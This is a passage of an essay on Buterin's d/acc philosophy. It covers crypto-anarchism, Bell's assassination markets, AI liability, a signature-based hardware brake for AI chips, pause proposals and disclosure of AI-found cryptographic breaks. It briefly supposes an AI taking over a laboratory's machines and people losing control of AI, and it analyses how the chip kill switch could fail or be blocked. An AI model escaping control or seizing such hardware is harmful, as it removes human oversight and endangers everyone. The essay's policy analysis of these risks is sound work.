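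But Alexander saw that power could itself go wrong. Writing about ordinary politics, he called it a "rookie mistake" to fix a corrupted system by putting it under another system that is told not to become corrupt. He preferred to set several decent systems against one another and let people leave any that became terrible. Buterin quoted this passage in December 2017 to support his own plan for governing blockchains, in which developers, coin holders, users and established norms would all count and none would decide alone. Alexander therefore influenced him directly, in favor of dispersed power. The two are close on how to run institutions today, but further apart on whether checks and balances can survive superintelligence.

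The best evidence that coordination failures can be fixed without a central authority comes from outside cryptocurrency. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers made the rule themselves and enforced it with fines. Their example shows that people can protect a shared resource without a distant ruler or a benevolent machine.

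Törbel's farmers had advantages that rival laboratories lack, though. They could count one another's cows, they expected to be neighbors for life, and an overgrazed meadow would grow back. Hive's founders could also recover from a failure by copying their records and starting again, but the world could not recover that way from a catastrophe caused by a race between laboratories.

Buterin's emergency brake for AI hardware borrows from both centralized and decentralized approaches. The chips would stop unless several bodies kept signing authorizations, so a disagreement among the signers would halt AI. This closely resembles his 2017 principle of making the dangerous action the one that needs coordination, although he doesn't make the connection himself. But every chipmaker would have to build in the check, since any that left it out could sell to whoever wanted to keep racing to develop AI.

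## What role should the state have?

Only governments could force every large chipmaker to include Buterin's emergency brake. Timothy May, the anarchist who co-founded the cypherpunks, wanted a world in which governments could no longer enforce such a rule. He expected cryptography to put much of economic life beyond their control, which he called crypto anarchy. He described it in 1988 in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, a one-page pastiche of Marx and Engels. May (1992) told the cypherpunks' mailing list that he had read it aloud at the group's founding meeting that September.

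### The case for opting out

To enforce a law about trade, officials usually have to find out who is trading. Suppose Alice sells Bob an engine design. They know each other only by pseudonyms, communicate through remailers and use untraceable digital cash for payment. A tax inspector would need a name, an amount and a country, but has none of them. Alice and Bob can't sue each other either, so each relies on the other's reputation, and May advised traders not to risk too much on any single deal.

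May's own example was a credit check. By his account, US law stopped lenders from using most credit records more than seven years old. He thought a lender should be free to consider that an applicant went bankrupt in 1980. A "data haven" abroad could keep the old records and sell them to anonymous customers. The law would still exist, but officials couldn't tell who had broken it.

May defended all this at length in his 1994 guide, *The Cyphernomicon*. He saw crypto anarchy as a way for people to withdraw from the state without attacking anyone. He argued that two strangers doing business without knowing each other's country don't use the courts and police that governments often cite to justify regulation. He granted that criminals would benefit, but replied that closed doors also hide crimes and "we don't ban closed doors." He had no faith in voting as an alternative because he thought most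 voters wanted to take their neighbors' money.

May also found it hard to imagine crypto anarchy causing as much harm as states, which had killed a hundred million people or more in the twentieth century. This is a serious argument, because no private murderer has come near Stalin's or Mao's toll. But it leaves out the deaths that governments prevent. The worst killers on May's list were also dictators, the rulers most willing to jail people for using encryption.

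His main prediction has not come true so far. "Long-term, this stuff nukes tax collection," he told a journalist in the 1990s, in an interview excerpted by Elon University. Rich countries collect at least as large a share of national income in tax as they did then. Most people earn wages that their employers report, and live in houses that tax inspectors can see.

### The costs May accepted

May was open about the drawbacks. In the manifesto, he predicted trade in national secrets and stolen goods, and "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". In the later guide, he added bribery, easier spying and a wider gap between rich and poor. He also expected more contract killings, because people who can't take a broken deal to court may enforce it with death threats. When May described these markets to Eric Drexler in 1988, Drexler was aghast and told him it was immoral even to keep working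 on the idea.

May judged that the benefits outweighed the harms "on the whole", though he admitted that many readers wouldn't find this convincing. This was partly because he counted some of the killings as benefits. He wrote that certain politicians deserved to die and that anonymous markets might bring this about. Elsewhere in *Cyphernomicon*, he suggested that nuclear terrorism "may knock out a few cities", and that this might be worth accepting to bring down welfare states. Someone who merely dislikes surveillance has no reason to accept that trade. May warned that many cypherpunks found his conclusions disturbing.

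He advised potential victims to hide behind pseudonyms, improve their physical security and "console" themselves with the thought that wars kill more people. Judges and journalists have to work under their own names, so pseudonyms are of little use to them.

May also asked whether people should stop any technology before anyone deploys it. For years he had mostly answered no, with nuclear and biological weapons as the only clear exceptions. He didn't explain who would stop those weapons once governments had lost the power to tax people and police their trade. He promised in his manifesto a market for anything "which can be put into words and pictures", which would include instructions for making a virus. The easily made weapons of mass destruction that Bostrom worries about are therefore a much harder problem for crypto-anarchism than tax evasion or old credit records.

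### Jim Bell's betting pool

In the mid-1990s Jim Bell, a computer engineer in Washington state, turned one of the harms May had described into a political program called "Assassination Politics". In *Unholy mix of encryption, anonymity, and digital cash*, a reprint of his reporting on the case, the journalist Declan McCullagh (2000) explains that people would contribute anonymously to a pool on a named official. Whoever correctly predicted the time of the official's death, presumably the killer, would collect the money. Bell believed that fear of the pools would rid the world of governments, armies and nuclear weapons.

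He claimed to derive this from the libertarian rule that nobody may start using force. Bell (1996), in *SAY WHAT?*, a reply to a critic on the cypherpunk list, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Governments collect taxes by threatening people, so taxation is an attack.
2. Everyone who works for a government benefits from the taxes and shares the guilt.
3. Victims may use whatever force it takes to stop an attack.
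4. Killing one tax collector, or ten, would not stop the rest, so there is no limit on the force that taxpayers may use.

The critic, Simon Spero, had objected that Bell was defending arbitrary violence and that no libertarian could justify it. The second step is especially weak, because it makes a forest ranger a legitimate target. Bell said he would not treat a ranger like a federal sniper, but he conceded that he couldn't stop other people from running pools by other rules. He saw this lack of central control as the beauty of the idea.

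In *Jim Bell article excerpt* (1998), McCullagh pointed out that anyone with spare change could also pay to have a nosy neighbor or an irritating grocery clerk killed. Bell replied that "nothing stops you from contributing to my death". He hoped assassins might charge more for victims who didn't deserve it.

McCullagh remembered that the cypherpunks responded angrily and that even the group's founders were appalled. That description doesn't fit May very well. *Bell, Detweiler, Ravings, and Whatnot* (Bell, 1996) quotes a March 1996 exchange in which May says he had worked out anonymous assassination markets in 1988 and hints at holes in Bell's logic. May later complained that people were crediting the idea to Bell, whom he called "a relative latecomer".

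Armed tax agents raided Bell's home in April 1997 and arrested him in May. Prosecutors accused him of obstructing government employees and using false Social Security numbers. Many members of the list then became more sympathetic to him because they thought the government was punishing him for his writing. In December a judge sentenced him to 11 months in prison, according to *Columbian squib on Bell sentencing* (1997). A jury later convicted him of interstate stalking, and he appealed the conviction and his ten-year sentence to the Ninth Circuit in *U.S. v. Bell*. According to *Fourth Day*, an account of the stalking trial, a witness testified that the government was not prosecuting Bell for the essay. These cases therefore didn't decide whether publishing such a plan is a crime.

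Bell's assassination market undermines May's claim that crypto anarchy is only a way of withdrawing, because the victims never agreed to take part. Encryption usually favors the defender, but here it would protect the killer's name and payment, while the victim would have only locks and bodyguards. Because d/acc prefers defense, its supporters have a reason to reject such a market, and crypto-anarchism doesn't provide that reason.

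### What Buterin wants from governments

Buterin agrees with May that governments can become monstrous, but he also worries about places that no government can reach. In *My techno-optimism* he quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Distance used to limit what a bad ruler could do, and he fears that AI will remove that limit. He adds that distance also left local strongmen free to steal and oppress, harms that May's tally of state crimes leaves out.

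In August 2024 Buterin explained why the cypherpunks' attitude was no longer enough. *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, his essay on the ideas of Glen Weyl and others, describes the cypherpunks as building tools to escape the rules of powerful outsiders. But a blockchain lasts for years and keeps changing, so its users also have to make their own rules and pay for shared research. He concluded that the ideology that maintains crypto "needs to transcend the ideology that created it". He was writing about how blockchain communities govern themselves, which is far from endorsing the state, but he saw the same tension between freedom and coordination throughout modern society.

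In January 2026 Buterin stated more directly that institutions are neither allies nor enemies by nature. The US government's record with encryption illustrates this. With the Clipper chip, it tried to give itself a way to decrypt private conversations, and it later organized the search for encryption that quantum computers can't break. May would have had to treat the second project as an exception, while Buterin's position lets him judge each project by what it does.

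Buterin breaks most clearly with crypto-anarchism when he praises the Montreal Protocol and publicly funded solar research. A thinning ozone layer affects everyone, and individuals cannot use encryption to escape it.

He is much warier of letting a government or company keep a dangerous technology for itself. Before the 2023 essay, he polled his followers on three platforms about whether one party should have a monopoly on a technology too dangerous for general use, or everyone should wait ten years. Large majorities chose to wait, whichever monopolist he named, though his followers aren't a representative sample. His January 2025 proposals follow the same principle.

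### Making someone pay for AI harms

The first of those proposals, in *d/acc*, was legal liability. California had debated SB-1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Buterin thought such thresholds went out of date too quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, regardless of how engineers build AI in a particular year.

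He would first make users liable, since they decide what an AI does. A user who has to pay for the damage will prefer a tool that keeps checking what she wants over an agent that acts alone for days. Many users couldn't afford to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that offer AI as a service liable, and perhaps those that develop it. His most original suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of hacked equipment. If an AI took over a laboratory's machines and used them to cause a disaster, the laboratory would owe damages, which gives every laboratory a reason to secure its machines.

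Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company can lose only what it is worth, and after human extinction no one could sue. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $100 million. It therefore has reason to spend only a thousandth as much on safety as the danger warrants.

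The proposal also conflicts with Buterin's plans for private access to AI, because a court can't collect money from a user it can't identify. In the anonymous payment system he designed with Crapis, users who cheat can lose their deposit, but someone who has deposited $1,000 and helps cause a disaster loses only $1,000. Buterin could keep users anonymous and make the AI company pay instead, but the company would then have a strong reason to ask for names.

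### Three signatures a week

If liability proved too weak, Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He suggested building it into industrial AI chips:

1. Each chip has a sealed component that can check the signatures of three major international bodies. At least one of them must have no ties to any military.
2. Once a week, each body signs a message saying that AI hardware may keep running. The message doesn't name any particular chip or owner.
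3. A chip that receives all three signatures runs for another week. Otherwise it stops.
4. As an extra precaution, the chip can demand proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain. The three bodies then couldn't secretly send them to a favored army or company during a pause.

In terms of Buterin's trust models, keeping AI running is an N-of-N task because every body must act. Stopping it is a 1-of-N task, since any one body can halt everything by doing nothing. A UN Security Council veto has almost the reverse effect, because one country's refusal usually leaves things as they are.

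Some invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff in Buterin's requirement for all three signatures. Suppose each body has a 1 percent chance of accidentally failing to sign in any week. Suppose also that in a real emergency, each has a 50 percent chance of withholding its signature, because governments and companies will press it to keep AI running. Assume the bodies fail and decide independently.

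| Signatures a chip needs | Chance of an accidental halt within a year | Chance of a halt in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 79% | 88% |
| Two of three | 1.5% | 50% |
| One of three | 0.005% | 13% |

Requiring signatures from all three bodies makes a halt in an emergency much more likely, but it also makes accidental halts more likely. Most accidental halts would end as soon as the missing signature arrived, and a grace period of a few days would prevent many of them. But the bodies may not be independent. If the same two governments fund all three, those governments could pressure all of them to sign.

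Because the chips need signatures from all three bodies, a thief who steals one body's signing key can't keep the chips running during a pause, but someone who destroys a key or keeps its owner offline can stop the world's AI. A body could also demand favors in return for its signature. A country far behind in AI might welcome a halt, which would give it a reason to seek influence over one of the three bodies.

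Much of the design reflects a cypherpunk's suspicion of whoever is in charge. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their armed forces, and the companies that work closely with them, from any safety law. Unlike a court order, a signature that works for every chip can't include such exemptions. He also leaves consumer devices alone and accepts less than a complete shutdown, so that nobody has to put spy chips in laptops or coerce small countries. He rejects the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win the AI race and then force limits on China, and would rather restrict everyone equally if restrictions are necessary.

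### A switch that someone might misuse

Thirty years earlier, May made a good argument against devices like this one. He imagined a company that sells home cameras for parents to watch their children, then adds a link to a central office, which customers on vacation might welcome. A repressive government can then make the link compulsory. May feared the same progression for voluntary schemes that gave a third party copies of people's encryption keys. These events made him reconsider his view that people should almost never stop a technology in advance. By the same reasoning, once every AI chip has a component that lets outsiders stop the chip, a later government needs only to change the rules for using that component.

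Buterin replies that having to go online every week for a signature is annoying enough to create pressure against extending the scheme to consumer devices. This protection is weak because phones and laptops already connect many times a day, and their owners wouldn't notice one more check. The shared signature protects people better, because a government that wanted to switch off one newspaper's computers would have to switch off everybody's, including its own. That safeguard lasts only while the sealed component accepts nothing but shared signatures, so outsiders would need to be able to inspect the design, and manufacturers would need to be prevented from altering it remotely.

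In the plurality essay, Buterin faced a milder version of May's problem. Google had announced that Android phones would listen for signs of a scam during calls and warn the user, without sending the conversation anywhere. Buterin thought this was exactly the kind of technology d/acc should encourage. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, objected, and he admitted he couldn't easily dismiss her objection. Even a protective tool that runs entirely on your own device can give a future government something to demand access to.

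### Would a pause come in time?

Critics who fear AI more than they fear governments make the opposite complaint, that the brake would be too weak. Buterin concedes that it is a stopgap, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

As a rough estimate, suppose a supercomputer is a million times as powerful as a laptop, and better chips and programs close that gap in five years. People would then get about 16 times as much out of a typical machine each year. At that pace, progress would cancel a 90 percent cut in computing power in about 10 months and a 99 percent cut in about 20. The real delay might be longer, because researchers need computing power to improve their programs. Buterin hopes people would treat the delay like wartime and get far more done than in ordinary years.

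Some researchers think one or two years would be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal for a pause of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train the most advanced models and instead sell chips that can only run existing ones. People could keep using AI during that pause, so ten years is easier to imagine than under Buterin's scheme, which would stop the chips altogether. But the chips might run only approved models, and someone would have to decide which models to approve.

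The brake might also come too late, because chips already in data centers don't have the sealed component. If every new chip had it from today, total computing power doubled each year, and nobody retired the old chips, the old ones would still supply half the total after one year and an eighth after three. A 90 percent cut would become possible after about three years and four months, and a 99 percent cut after more than six and a half years. Buterin was planning for a world in which superintelligence might be five years away. Governments could make these cuts possible sooner by ordering owners of older chips to shut them down, but that would bring back the legal exemptions he wanted to avoid.

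### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but he did not propose to halt training. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly that summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, about the same amount of time that Buterin had wanted to gain.

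Buterin went further that autumn than he had in 2025, when he wanted a pause only in an emergency. On November 3, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, most of which would limit building. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin defended the movement behind these measures five days later. He reasoned that better programs would let today's data centers do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He thought the world would lose little by waiting and would gain time to prepare for cyberattacks and engineered diseases. He expected medical and scientific research to slow by much less than AI, since it depends on many things besides AI.

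The local bans lack most of the safeguards in his 2025 design. They apply only where voters pass them, so a company can build in the next county or another country. But they don't require a central body to control a switch, which may be why he could support them without waiting for an emergency.

He has also suggested a compromise between those who want to speed up AI development and those who want to slow it down. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג* reports that governments and companies would agree beforehand on "slowdown triggers", such as a pandemic, a jump in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI. Development would continue until one of these occurred. He wanted the public to be able to verify the agreements, and he urged Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to promote them on their social networks. Both sides can commit to a trigger while they still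 disagree about the danger, but somebody has to judge whether it has occurred. This is harder for loss of control, which laboratories may argue about for months, than for unemployment, where the figures are fairly easy to check.

Buterin still objects to a slowdown if those imposing it must first gain a commanding lead. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) covers his criticism of "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He warned that these laboratories might come to distrust one another too. He preferred to strengthen defenses more widely, split up the files that make up a trained model, and give more people access to models they can run themselves. Lifland wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China. Buterin's chips would need a similar agreement,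 and Nautilus reports that as of October neither Washington nor Beijing had been willing to slow AI through regulation.

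## Who chooses which technologies to speed up, and what should be published?

Most of d/acc can go ahead without a treaty between the United States and China. A donor can pay for air filters now, but someone must first decide that they deserve the money. D/acc combines two traditions that conflict over such decisions. Under credible neutrality, which it takes from Ethereum, designers should not write favored outcomes into their rules, while differential technological development requires people to sort technologies and favor some of them.

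The two traditions also disagree about publishing. Cypherpunks and Ethereum's developers release their designs so that anyone can check them, while many people who worry about human extinction think some discoveries should stay secret.

### Sorting technologies with blurred edges

Buterin recognized the first conflict in *My techno-optimism*, where he complained that fully neutral quadratic funding would pay for both sides of a war. D/acc needs a rule that can distinguish an air filter from a missile, but somebody has to write that rule. He defended his own rough sorting of technologies by comparing "defense" with "freedom", a word people keep using even though they disagree about whether high taxes make us less free, or more free because they pay for things we would otherwise worry about.

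Nielsen expected sorting technologies into offensive and defensive to be "very tricky". Many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. He tried a simple test, in which a technology is offensive if it lets a group that has it kill people elsewhere, and defensive if it lets the group save them. The test fails because a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, but nobody would call the vaccine offensive. He thought it was often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping.

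Reviewers can do much better than a neutral rule even if the line between defensive and offensive technology is blurred. Suppose a fund receives 100 applications, half of which would help defenders and half attackers, and its reviewers sort them correctly 80 percent of the time. The fund would pay for 40 helpful projects and 10 harmful ones, whereas a lottery for the same 50 grants would pay for about 25 of each.

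But one mistake can outweigh all their successes. If each helpful project saves 1,000 lives, the 40 together save 40,000. If one of the ten harmful projects has a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 100 million people, it causes 100,000 deaths on average. Buterin's defense therefore works for ordinary technologies but is weakest for the potentially catastrophic ones that worry him most.

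### Who has chosen so far

In practice, Buterin has made many of the choices himself. In January 2022 CryptoRelief, the Indian Covid fund that had received his Shiba Inu coins, returned $100 million to him. In an announcement reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *vitalik creates usd100m org to fund covid science and relief*, he said he would "personally deploy these funds" with help from science advisors. He co-founded Balvi to direct the money to riskier projects with higher potential rewards.

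The following year he and CryptoRelief's founder, Sandeep Nailwal, committed another $100 million. According to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*, $90 million came from the original Shiba donation and $10 million from Buterin. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pledges millions for COVID-19, future pandemic research* quotes him as saying that the two men had "jointly concluded" that the projects were "high-impact" and needed further grants.

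CoinGape reported that Balvi's early grants included $2.5 million for RaDVaC, which develops open-source vaccines. Another $15 million went to the University of California, San Diego, for an institute that studies airborne disease. These grants fit d/acc well, but an outsider couldn't have picked the same ones from a set of applications by using "high-impact" as the criterion. The other funding methods the Ethereum community has tried are closer to neutral.

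| Funding method | Who chooses | Stated criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Balvi | Buterin, with science advisors | high-risk, high-reward work on Covid and future pandemics |
| Gitcoin's quadratic rounds | organizers decide who may enter, then donors decide | how many people give, and how much |
| Optimism's retroactive rounds | selected badgeholders | what a project has already achieved |
| Deep funding | jurors, then AI models that imitate them | how much one project contributes to another |

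Only Balvi's criterion refers to protecting people. Balvi also depends the most on one person's judgment, and it has had far more money to spend than Gitcoin.

Buterin's position is easier to defend because he is a donor. He can decline to fund a project, but he can't forbid it, and other donors can sort technologies differently. A government's choice is harder to offset because few private donors could replace its funding. In 2022 the US government awarded $577 million to nine centers for discovering antiviral drugs, nearly three times what went to Buterin's pandemic projects. Times Higher Education's *Open science funding cuts leave us ‘unprepared’ for next pandemic* reported that the centers were unlikely to get funding beyond 2025.

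Ethereum's developers also have to choose what to work on first. In November 2026 a group called Ethlabs withdrew its proposal to make the network faster and proposed putting defenses against AI and quantum attacks first, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. This is differential technological development on a small scale, and developers can't make such a choice with a rule that treats speed and security as equally good.

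A funder can choose a goal and stay neutral among competing solutions by awarding money under a published rule. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply poor countries with suitable vaccines against pneumococcal disease. The donors picked the disease, but any company whose vaccine met the standard could compete for the money. A d/acc fund could pay for every cubic meter of clean air in a school, whether the school uses filters, ultraviolet lamps or open windows. It would still have to decide how much clean air matters compared with vaccines or secure software.

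### How should the market change?

Grants reach only a small part of the economy. Buterin wrote in 2023 that "maximize profit" would not lead to the right technologies. Nielsen asked how the market should change so that pursuing profit would lead to them, a question he thought Buterin's essay left open. Safety and security are often public goods, and he doubted that appealing to developers' values would be enough to supply them.

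Suppose filters for an office cost $1,000 a year. They save the owner $800 in sick days, and they save her employees' families and neighbors another $2,000 because fewer people bring infections home. The filters are worth $2,800 in total, but the owner won't buy them because she would lose $200. A $300 subsidy would change her mind. Nielsen mentions the carbon price as a model, and suggests in a footnote that taxing AI companies for the harm AI does might fund a basic income.

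Buterin's 2025 proposal for legal liability partly answers Nielsen. Like a carbon price, it makes people pay for harm without an official choosing which companies succeed. But liability gives nobody a reason to protect strangers from a danger that someone else created, so it wouldn't get the office owner to buy filters. To pay for that protection, Buterin relies on public-goods funding, which has raised little money so far.

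Nielsen also points out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic. Buterin favors vaccines that anyone may copy. Copying lowers the price, which helps patients during a pandemic, but it removes most of the profit that Nielsen hopes would attract companies beforehand. Donors or governments would have to provide that incentive instead.

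### When true information does harm

Copying also spreads knowledge, which can be dangerous in itself. In "Information Hazards" (2011), Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He cataloged possible harms but did not argue for censorship in general.

Some of his categories depend on how much an attacker learns. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from the general idea alone. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work, so its scientists knew that the effort was worthwhile. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because attackers learn from the discussion which part to look at. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had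 become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

Nielsen's main worry about d/acc is "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers d/acc a good start, but one that doesn't explain how to avoid discovering them, and he suspects that ignorance is the only workable protection. Air filters and vaccines don't help people stay ignorant of such recipes, and a movement that publishes its research may make it harder to do so.

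### Why security engineers publish

Security engineers have long done the opposite. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in France, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Thousands of soldiers may use the same system, so the enemy will probably capture it eventually. An army can replace a stolen key in a day, but replacing every machine may take years.

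Publishing a design also lets strangers find its mistakes. The Clipper chip's designers kept its encryption algorithm secret, but in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze experimented with a prototype and found a way around its police access feature. Each message carried information to help police recover the key, and the chip checked this information with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random data until some passed the check, then send messages that the police couldn't open. Secrecy had hidden this flaw from potential critics but didn't prevent someone from exploiting it.

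Open criticism can also end a false alarm. In 2024 a researcher named Chen announced a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, and reviewers quickly found a fatal error in its ninth step. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2024) celebrated this as a success for peer review. He added that people should still build systems that make it easy to swap algorithms, because the next claim might be correct.

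In terms of Buterin's trust models, checking a published design is a one-of-N task, since one competent critic is enough to find a flaw. Keeping a secret is an N-of-N task, because everyone who knows it has to stay silent.

But Kerckhoffs's principle depends on having a key that people can change. A cipher's designers can publish everything else because a new key restores security. People can't replace their immune systems, and developing, testing and distributing a vaccine may take months. So the success of open cryptography is weak evidence that biologists should publish everything.

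### An open vaccine

Buterin said that, in return for funding, CryptoRelief would insist that his pandemic projects open-source as much of their research "as is viable", according to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*. Balvi's gift to UC San Diego similarly requires all the research it funds to be public, according to BestColleges' *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego*.

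Balvi also supported PopVax, an Indian company that used AI to design a Covid vaccine called PVX-001. In Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*, Buterin presents the vaccine, then heading for trials in Australia, as a practical example of d/acc. He argues that open-sourcing vaccines lets people all over the world help make them and understand their medical properties.

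How well this argument works depends on what the developers publish. Trial results help doctors and patients and give an attacker almost nothing. Manufacturing instructions help a country that can't get doses from abroad, and the recipe for one vaccine reveals little about how to make a disease worse. Design software is harder to judge, because a program that predicts how a virus might change can help developers keep a vaccine working but might in principle also help someone who wants the virus to evade it.

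The Covid Moonshot, an open search for an antiviral drug, is good evidence that sharing early research can save time. Scientists around the world proposed more than 18,000 compounds, and the project released about 10,000 biochemical measurements as it made them. According to Times Higher Education, this work helped lead to ensitrelvir, a drug that Japan has approved. But candidate drugs are less useful to an attacker than software that predicts changes in a virus, so the Moonshot's success doesn't settle whether developers should publish such software.

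Nielsen doubts that publishing gives ordinary people much control. His web browser is open source, but in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given", because only a tiny fraction of people have the skill and resources to change such software. Likewise, few organizations can make vaccines, even with full instructions. This limits how many people can misuse published methods, but it also limits how much power open science takes away from experts.

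A sensible way to apply "as is viable" is to publish the vaccine, the trial results and the manufacturing instructions, and ask outside reviewers whether to release the design software. But the reviewers would then decide who may use one of the most valuable tools, and d/acc tries to avoid creating such gatekeepers. Outside review is worth that risk for software that could seriously help an attacker, because people can release the software later but can't recall it once it is public.

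### The quarrel over secret discoveries

Even cryptographers disagreed about publishing in late 2026. For weeks before Anthropic released its lattice papers on November 30, employees of AI companies hinted at breakthroughs on social media, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had such results. On November 29 an Anthropic engineer shared the website of CIRG, an independent group of 21 cryptographers that reviews claimed breaks and advises on disclosing them. He then had to explain that he wasn't announcing anything.

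Part of the secret, the title of Anthropic's main paper, soon leaked. Charles Hoskinson, a co-founder of Ethereum, had learned the title and posted a hash of it so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. This worked even though reversing a good hash function is impractical. Hoskinson could have prevented it by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it.

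According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, Buterin called Anthropic's result "for now galactic", meaning useless at real-world sizes, "but nevertheless serious". Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumors began.

According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an unnamed official said the US government's December 2 warning concerned a different discovery, but the official would not name the companies that had reported it.

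Buterin wanted researchers to publish their findings instead of hinting at them. If a result was too dangerous to publish, he thought they should at least name the affected algorithms and describe the scale of the problem. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances* quotes his complaint that cryptography was becoming a "toxic social game" in which people flattered one another to move up "the leak chain". He also objected to governments hiding alarming news to prevent panic.

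His complaint about the leak chain is about neutrality. People who heard through friends could move their money or sell their coins before everyone else learned of the danger. There is no evidence here that anyone did so, but outsiders can't check, and credible neutrality requires that they be able to.

There is a good case for delaying publication somewhat. Software engineers usually report a flaw privately so that the developers can fix it before attackers learn the details. In October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and its developers released a fix before announcing the bug. In June Anthropic privately told the designers of HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, about an attack on it. The company published the attack on July 28, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the US government's standards process the next day.

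Researchers also need time to check their results. According to Coin Insider, Anthropic's Claude took about a week to develop an attack on a weakened version of AES, and two researchers spent nearly a month making sure it was correct. If companies announced every such result on the first day, they would cause many false alarms.

Even the limited disclosure Buterin asked for could help attackers. An announcement that some elliptic curve has a serious weakness is an idea hazard, because every capable mathematician would then know where to look. It could also prompt the hurried moves Buterin had warned against in October, as The Block reported in *'Don't rush anything'* (2026).

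Silence has a similar effect, though. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, argued in November that uncertainty about what AI can break might drive people away from sound schemes. He wanted AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their best models and to publish their failed attacks. CIRG later urged companies to publish failed attacks too. In a related case, Anthropic had already released partners in its Mythos program from an agreement that kept them from sharing the security flaws they found. It did so in May, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

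The useful length of a delay depends on how soon someone else will make the same discovery. Suppose a fix takes 12 weeks, and each week there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. The chance that an attacker finds it before the fix is ready is then 11 percent. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10 percent, the overall chance rises to 72 percent.

Private warnings also work best when somebody can fix the flaw for everyone. A company can send its customers an update, but Bitcoin and Ethereum account owners would each have to move their own funds, and they can't start until they know which algorithm is in danger. The NSA's December guidance gave them little to act on. Matishak and Martin report that the agency suggested larger versions of some older algorithms as a stopgap for secret and military networks, but didn't identify which method, if any, the new discoveries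 had weakened.

Buterin's compromise is therefore better suited to cryptocurrencies than to most software. Once researchers had checked the result, they could name the algorithm and say how urgent the problem is, then keep the method secret until a date announced in advance. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, already uses a standard deadline. It normally gives developers, including Google's own, 90 days to fix a flaw, so nobody has to bargain for a later date. Cryptocurrency owners would need longer, since Ethereum's upgrades aren't expected to be finished until mid-2028.
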